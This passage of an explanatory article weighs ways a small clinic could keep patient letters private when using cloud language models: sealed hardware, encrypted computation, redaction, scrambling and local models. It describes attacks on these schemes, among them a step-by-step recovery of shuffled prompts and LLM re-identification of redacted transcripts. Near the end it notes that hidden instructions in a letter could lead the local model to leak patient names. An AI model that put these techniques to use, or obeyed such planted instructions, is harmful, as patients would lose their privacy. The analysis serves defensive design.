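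This attack falls within AMD's own threat model, which assumes that the host's software is malicious. The researchers propose changes to the hardware, so chips already in service will probably stay vulnerable. A client can protect itself by refusing attestation evidence from that generation of chips.

Both platforms have had other flaws. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, an attack in which malicious startup firmware skips two calls that should lock AMD's memory routing. The host can then read a confidential machine's memory and forge its reports. According to CRN, Google's engineers found five vulnerabilities in Intel TDX, one of which would have let an operator defeat its protection completely. Intel has fixed them. Such fixes protect the clinic only if its proxy checks the firmware version in the report and rejects old versions.

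### What the clinic still has to trust

A sealed service replaces trust in the provider's staff with trust in four other things.

The clinic has to trust the chip makers, because the hardware's guarantees depend on their signatures and few outsiders can examine their designs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a study of NVIDIA's confidential mode, found that much of it exists only inside the GPU or as compiled programs, and that its complexity makes the guarantees hard to reason about. Cohere acknowledges that some firmware from the hardware vendor and the cloud platform is closed. Attestation can prove that this firmware is genuine, but not that it is free of flaws.

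The clinic also has to trust an attestation service. On Intel machines, Intel Trust Authority checks the evidence and issues a token that lasts a few minutes. On AMD machines, the clinic's proxy checks the processor's evidence itself and relies on NVIDIA's service for the GPU. Intel offers signed SGX reports as proof that its service is running unmodified code, but WireTap extracted a key that signs such reports.

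Attestation confirms which software is running, but not whether that software keeps data private. If the approved model server copied every prompt to an outside address, the fingerprints would still match. Cohere publishes its source code and lets anyone rebuild it to confirm the fingerprints, so someone who inspected the code would see the copying. The clinic has nobody to do this and depends on independent researchers taking an interest in the product.

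Finally, the client has to make the check. Cohere's web application shows a badge for each vault, but Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* calls that display informational. The proxy on the clinic's side blocks unsafe connections. Cohere writes that proxy too, so the clinic should control when it updates. If the clinic's software supplier or a gateway runs the proxy instead, that company sees every prompt before encrypting it. A client that required valid attestation would presumably have refused Phala's incompletely protected server, but requests arriving through OpenRouter were exposed.

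If all four hold, the inference provider's row in the clinic's grid shrinks considerably:

| Adversary | Documents | Questions | Answers | Access patterns | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inference provider running a sealed service** | **None through prompts** | **Times and approximate lengths** | **Times and approximate lengths** | **None** | **None that open prompts** |

The row covers only answers. The clinic would also have to move its embeddings to a sealed service, or the embedding service would still read all 80,000 passages and every question.

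### Abuse monitoring without readers

If a provider's staff can't read prompts, monitoring for misuse has to run inside the trusted hardware. A classifier there can read each prompt, block the dangerous ones and report only that it blocked them. NCC Group's review of Private AI Compute covered safety modules within the system. Cohere promises in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* that the operator's monitoring exposes no prompts or answers.

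This works well for requests that are recognisably harmful on their own, but much less well when somebody has to interpret a flag. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 3% of the clinic's prompts. The provider learns that an account triggers 15 alarms a day. The account of someone planning a poisoning might look the same. In an ordinary service, an employee would read a few prompts and see the difference, but that would mean reading patients' letters. In a sealed service, the provider can suspend the account, ignore the alarms or ask the clinic to explain. The clinic could show the provider a selection of harmless prompts, but a poisoner could do the same.

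Patterns across many requests are even harder to detect. A person could split a harmful project into fifty innocent-looking questions, and a service that deletes each request after answering it can't connect them. The software could keep an encrypted history inside the TEE, but Apple's rule against keeping data prohibits that. Anonymous tokens, which Google uses, also make it harder to act on a flagged request, because the system that flags it can't identify the sender. The provider can still limit how many requests each token allows.

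The alarms can also leak data. Fifteen yes-or-no flags have 32,768 combinations, enough to single out any of the clinic's 20,000 letters. Customers therefore need to know exactly what the monitor may report, and NVIDIA recommends that the parties agree on logging rules along with the approved software. Publishing the classifier would let customers confirm that it looks only for abuse, but would also let abusers privately test ways to evade it. A provider that keeps the classifier secret can still commit to its fingerprint, which proves that nobody has changed the classifier since the last check without revealing what it flags.

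The MiniMax case suggests that openness is worth some loss of secrecy, since customers would not have learned that the company was extracting links if researchers had not planted some. In a sealed service with published code, a link extractor would have to be part of the measured software, where an outsider could find it before sending a prompt.

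## Encrypted computation, redaction and local models

A sealed machine still decrypts the clinic's prompt inside somebody else's building. The clinic can avoid that by having the provider compute on ciphertext, by disguising the prompt before sending it, or by running a model itself. One invented passage, which the warfarin question might retrieve, makes it possible to follow which words go out under each method:

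> Mrs Grace Okafor, born 3 May 1951, retired head of the island's school, came in on 12 March with a gastric bleed, and her warfarin was stopped.

### Computing on ciphertext

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply numbers it can't read. In a toy version for single bits, the clinic's secret key is 101. To encrypt a bit, the clinic adds a small random even number and a random multiple of 101, so a 1 might become 1 + 6 + 707 = 714 and a 0 might become 0 + 4 + 505 = 509. To decrypt, it divides by 101 and looks at the remainder, which is odd for a 1 (here 7) and even for a 0 (here 4). The server can multiply 714 by 509 without the key. The product, 363,426, leaves a remainder of 28, which is even, so it decrypts to 0, the correct result of 1 × 0.

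Each multiplication makes the remainder grow. If the server multiplies three encrypted 1s, the remainder should be 7 × 7 × 7 = 343, but dividing by 101 leaves 40, so the clinic reads a 0 where the answer is 1. The server has to refresh its ciphertexts before that happens, which is called bootstrapping. Systems for language models mostly use CKKS, a scheme that packs thousands of decimal numbers into one ciphertext and has a similar limit. In the set-up used in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026), a ciphertext allows 13 multiplications in a row between refreshes. One refresh takes 0.37 seconds on an NVIDIA H100, roughly a thousand times as long as a multiplication.

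Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying by weights and adding, which suits this method, but the non-linear steps are harder. Softmax, which turns scores into attention weights, needs exponentials and a division, so the server has to replace them with polynomials. The polynomial 1 + x + x²/2 is close to eˣ at x = 1 (2.5 instead of 2.7) but far too low at x = 5 (18.5 instead of 148). A wider range of inputs requires more terms, and therefore more multiplications and more refreshes. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound under which the polynomial's degree grows in proportion to the width of the range. A few of the numbers inside a language model are far larger than the rest, so the polynomial applied to all of them has to cover a wider range.

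Fan and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious server. They treat the model's weights, the prompt's length and the running time as public, and exclude side channels and servers that break the protocol. A malicious server would still lack the key, but it could run a cheaper model and the clinic would have no proof. Only one company does the computing, so the guarantee doesn't depend on two companies not colluding. CKKS relies on a mathematical problem closely related to the one behind the post-quantum standards, so the weaknesses announced in December probably don't help anyone who records the ciphertext.

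Secure multiparty computation keeps data private only if the companies involved don't combine their pieces of it. To split the number 7 between two companies, the clinic gives the first a random digit, 9, and the second an 8, because the last digit of 9 + 8 = 17 is 7. Neither company can learn anything about the 7 from its own digit. To multiply the secret by a weight of 3, each company multiplies its digit by 3 and keeps the last digit of the result, which gives 7 and 4. The clinic adds these to get 11 and keeps the last digit, 1, which is also the last digit of 3 × 7 = 21.

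Multiplying two secret numbers is harder, because some terms combine one company's share with the other's. The companies have to exchange masked numbers for every such product, and a softmax takes many rounds of these exchanges. The usual designs assume that all parties are honest-but-curious and don't collude, since two colluding companies could recover the secret by adding their shares, 9 and 8 in the example. In other versions the customer is one of the two parties, which removes the collusion problem but leaves the customer with half of the traffic and much of the work.

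### Two hours for an answer

The fastest published time per token for a model of seven billion parameters or more seems to be 33 seconds, from *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park et al., 2026). That figure is the time for one layer multiplied by 32, and it excludes the step that chooses the next token. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto et al., 2026) reports less than 100 seconds. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang et al., 2026) reports nearly the fastest time for reading a prompt, though it cites 20 seconds for a system that Park's team tuned by hand. Among the multiparty systems, PUMA takes about five minutes per token according to *From Models to Services* (2026), and BumbleBee takes about eight according to *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026).

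| System | Method | Model | Hardware or parties | Reading 128 private tokens | Each token of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Homomorphic | Llama-2-7B | Eight RTX 4090 GPUs | 85 s | 33 s |
| Yu and colleagues | Homomorphic | Llama-3-8B | GPU | Not given | Under 100 s |
| You and colleagues | Homomorphic | Llama-3-8B | Eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | 21.6 s | Not given |
| Fan and colleagues | Homomorphic | Llama-3-8B | One H100 GPU | 366 s | Not given |
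| PUMA | Multiparty | 7 billion parameters | Three parties | Not given | About 300 s |
| BumbleBee | Multiparty | LLaMA-7B | Two parties, ordinary processors | Not given | About 480 s |

At 33 seconds a token, the clinic's 200-token answer would take an hour and 50 minutes. Reading the prompt would add at least seven minutes, since its 2,400 tokens of letters make 19 batches of 128. Park and colleagues can handle 4,096 tokens, but they encrypt only the last 128, which would expose most of the clinic's prompt, where nearly everything is private. Answering 500 questions a day would keep 38 eight-GPU servers busy around the clock, running a model far weaker than the ones the clinic can rent today. With a tenfold speed-up, the doctor would still wait 11 minutes for an answer.

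These systems also need the clinic's server to stay online to decrypt each result, pick the token and send it back encrypted. Kanpak and Unat removed that requirement, but their system takes 544 seconds per token for GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards. *Inference*, documentation from the encryption software company Zama, describes a system in which the customer computes all the non-linear layers. Llama 1B then exchanges around 18 MB per token, or about 49 GB for one of the clinic's questions, which would take more than an hour on a 100-megabit line. A clinic able to do that could run a model this small itself.

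Multiparty systems can be fast with small models. In *FuseFSS* (2026), two servers take three seconds to process 128 tokens with BERT-large, a model that analyzes text but doesn't generate it. Each run uses up 37 GB of key material prepared in advance, so 500 runs a day would need 18.5 TB daily.

Under all these schemes, neither the information about Mrs Okafor nor the question leaves the building in readable form. The provider still learns when the clinic asks and roughly how long the texts are. But the provider has to run the protocol, as *From Models to Services* points out, so a clinic can't use these schemes with a service that expects ordinary text.

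### Redacting the prompt

Redaction needs no help from the provider. The clinic's application removes identifying details before it sends the prompt, keeps a private list of what it removed, and puts the names back into the answer. The question itself contains no names, so it goes out unchanged with passages like this one:

> [PATIENT 17], born [DATE], retired head of the island's school, came in on [DATE] with a gastric bleed. Warfarin stopped.

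A redacted record can still identify a person to readers who know the community, such as people living on the same island. Redaction has no provable privacy guarantee, because its strength depends on what the reader already knows. But it protects equally against the provider, its insiders and anyone who steals the provider's logs.

The software also misses things. *Morpheus* (2026) describes a redaction program for Greek medical notes that runs entirely on the hospital's own machines. It removed 96.59% of 7,937 identifiers, yet 42% of the 500 notes kept at least one. The two figures fit together, because a note contained about 16 identifiers on average and

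1 − 0.9659¹⁶ ≈ 43%

Most of the remaining identifiers named a hospital or other institution. No patient's full name, telephone number or date of birth remained, but 10.4% of the notes still contained an identifier linked to the patient. Eight of the clinic's passages contain about as much text as two letters, so if its letters resembled those notes, about 20% of its prompts, or 100 a day, would contain such an identifier. The true rate may be higher, because *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) found identifiers that both the software and the reference annotations used to grade it had missed.

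Removing more text from medical records also removes clinical information. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), doctors examined details that redaction models had removed by mistake. For one model, 444 of 500 such removals affected clinically relevant information. A program that mistakes "Parkinson" for a surname, for example, could delete a diagnosis. *Redakto* (2026) reports that anonymised texts kept most of their usefulness in the majority of cases, but its tests covered many kinds of text and were not specific to medicine.

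A language model can also work out who a redacted text is about. *AgentDoxx* (2026) gave 143 transcripts to 12 model configurations, most of them with web search, and asked whom each transcript described. The average success rate was 75% on the original transcripts, 62% after software had blanked out names and similar entities, and 35% after a heavier redaction of selected spans. Kimi K3 Max identified 85% of the people even with names blanked out. Web search helped considerably. GPT-4.1 Mini identified 42% of the people in the original transcripts with it and 11% without it.

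Mrs Okafor may be less visible online than the people in those transcripts, which would make her harder to find this way. But the provider would receive passages about her repeatedly. If she stayed "PATIENT 17" all year, somebody could combine the details from every prompt, so the application should renumber patients for each prompt.

Substitution replaces details with invented ones instead of blanking them out, so the passage might begin "Mrs Helen Marsh, born 19 June 1949". A real name the software overlooks is then hard to tell from the invented ones. The passage still mentions the retired head of the school, though. Some schemes also randomly swap ordinary words for similar ones, which could turn "warfarin" into "heparin" and ruin the doctor's question. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation*, tested several schemes that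 disguise words or embeddings. Accuracy fell by more than 30%, and attackers still recovered over half of the tokens.

### Sending scrambled numbers

In another family of schemes, the provider receives the model's intermediate results in shuffled order instead of words. These results are a long list of numbers for each token. *PermLLM* (2024), advertised in its title as private inference within three seconds, uses shuffling to avoid the slow non-linear steps of multiparty computation. According to the paper, shuffling lacks a full mathematical guarantee but is secure in practice, because thousands of numbers allow "an almost infinite number of possible permutations".

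An attacker doesn't have to undo the shuffle. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, proceed as follows, using their own copy of the model:

1. Run the model on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time.
2. Compare the results with the numbers received for the first token, and keep the closest match.
3. Add every possible second token to the first, look for the closest match again, and continue to the end of the prompt.

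With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, recovering a 50-token prompt one token at a time takes at most 6.4 million trials, compared with up to 128,000⁵⁰ for guessing whole prompts. Using a language model to suggest likely next tokens cuts the search to about 100 trials per token and the whole attack to about two minutes.

An attacker can get around the shuffling by sorting the numbers before comparing them. Suppose the model gives (0.2, −1.3, 0.9) for "warfarin" and (0.4, −1.1, 0.3) for "aspirin", and the provider receives (0.9, 0.2, −1.3). Sorted, the received numbers are (−1.3, 0.2, 0.9), which match the sorted numbers for "warfarin". If the scheme also shuffles the order of the tokens, the attacker compares each candidate with every position. Against both kinds of shuffling, the attack recovered 97.6% to 99.9% of 1,000 prompts without error, depending on the model (Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.1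 8B) and the layer. These prompts had at most 50 tokens, but the attack also succeeded in smaller tests on prompts with more than 200.

The conference version, *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025), reports that the attack also works against several defences that add noise. It proposes a replacement, Cascade, which divides the tokens among several companies and so again relies on the assumption that they don't pool what they hold.

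Lin and colleagues, most of them at TikTok's owner ByteDance, scramble both the prompt and the model. The clinic would create a secret codebook that replaces every token in the vocabulary with another, then alter the model's weights to match and add noise to hide the codebook. The provider would run the altered model on scrambled text such as "teapot seven blue". On a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters, accuracy fell by at most 3.5%, speed matched ordinary inference, and the attacks they tried recovered fewer than 5% of the tokens.

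This is by far the most practical of the disguises, but its security rests mainly on resistance to known attacks, and PermLLM also looked safe until someone found an attack that worked. The codebook stays the same, so a provider that handles 1.25 million of the clinic's tokens a day can count how often each one appears, as codebreakers do with simple ciphers. Lin and colleagues include such frequency attacks in their threat model. The clinic would also need a provider willing to host a private copy of a very large model for one small customer.

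### A model on the clinic's own machine

If the clinic runs both the search and the model itself, no text leaves the building. The weights have to fit in the graphics processor's memory, and the processor's read speed limits how fast an ordinary model can write, because it reads all the weights once per token. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes 35 GB. An RTX PRO 6000 has 96 GB of memory and reads 1.6 TB a second, according to You et al., so it could write at most 46 tokens a second and would need at least 4.4 seconds for a 200-token answer. The 671-billion-parameter model would need about 336 GB, or four of these cards.

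Suppose the machine costs $12,000 and lasts three years, and a technician maintains it for four hours a month at $60 an hour. That comes to $6,880 a year, or 5.5 cents for each of 125,000 questions. A cloud model that charged $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written would cost about one cent a question. The clinic would pay roughly $5,600 a year more to keep its letters on its own machine.

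It is harder to establish how much worse the answers would be. Palanisamy and Chalapathi note that small models generally know less and reason less well than large ones. Retrieval supplies the missing knowledge, which is much of what the doctor needs here. Open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights for anyone to run, also differ widely. In the AgentDoxx test on the original transcripts, Llama 4 Maverick identified 43% of the people, while models from the Kimi and GLM families, whose makers have published many of their weights, reached 97%, the same as Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. But finding people on the web and reading medical letters are different skills. The clinic would learn more by putting a few hundred of its own past questions to both kinds of model and having a doctor mark the answers blind.

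A local model has one advantage in quality: it can read all 20,000 letters, because showing it more text exposes nothing. Overnight, it can note for each letter whether the patient stopped warfarin and why. At an assumed 2,000 tokens a second, reading the 24 million tokens would take about three hours and 20 minutes. The doctor can then search the resulting list for the answer.

### Asking the cloud an abstract question

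The clinic can also divide the work. Hybrid systems often keep the search local and have a cloud model write the answer. That removes the database host, but the inference provider still receives all eight passages. To keep them from the provider too, the local model has to read the letters while the cloud model sees only a general question. For the warfarin search, these words could leave the building:

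> What wording do doctors use when a patient stops warfarin because of bleeding?

The cloud model might suggest "withheld after melaena" or "INR 9, anticoagulation held", and the local model would look for those phrases in the letters. The provider learns that the clinic is interested in warfarin and bleeding, but nothing about Mrs Okafor.

This works when the difficult part of a question is general. If the doctor wants to know why a particular patient bled, the cloud model needs her other drugs, her age and her test results, so the question reveals about as much as a redacted letter would. Even a general question can identify someone. If a clinic on a small island asks about a rare hereditary disease, neighbours who saw the question could probably name the family.

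The local model also controls what is sent to the cloud, and it reads letters written by outsiders. Hidden instructions in a letter could lead it to put patients' names into the question it sends. Lin and colleagues note that the privacy of text rewritten by a language model is hard to quantify. The clinic should therefore have an ordinary program check each outgoing question against its patient list and show the question to the doctor before it is sent.

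### Who can still read the letters

The local design removes the inference provider and the database host, so the clinic would have to do their security work. The whole collection, its index and the model would be in one room.

Disk encryption helps protect data on a stolen machine if someone has to type a password when the server starts. A server that restarts by itself after a power cut must store its key on the machine, so a thief would get the key along with the disk.

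Slow patching is probably the greater danger. If the clinic installs updates once a month, a newly published flaw stays open for 15 days on average. Ten serious flaws a year would leave the server exposed for up to 150 days, compared with ten days for a provider that patches within a day. Model-serving software is new and changes quickly, so updates come often. Palanisamy and Chalapathi also list tampering with the local index and weaker monitoring among the risks of local systems. An attacker could also steal the remote login that the supplier that installed the machine may keep for maintenance.

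The clinic's own staff can still look up their neighbours' records, and in a practice with a dozen employees, the person who does so may also be the one who checks the access log.
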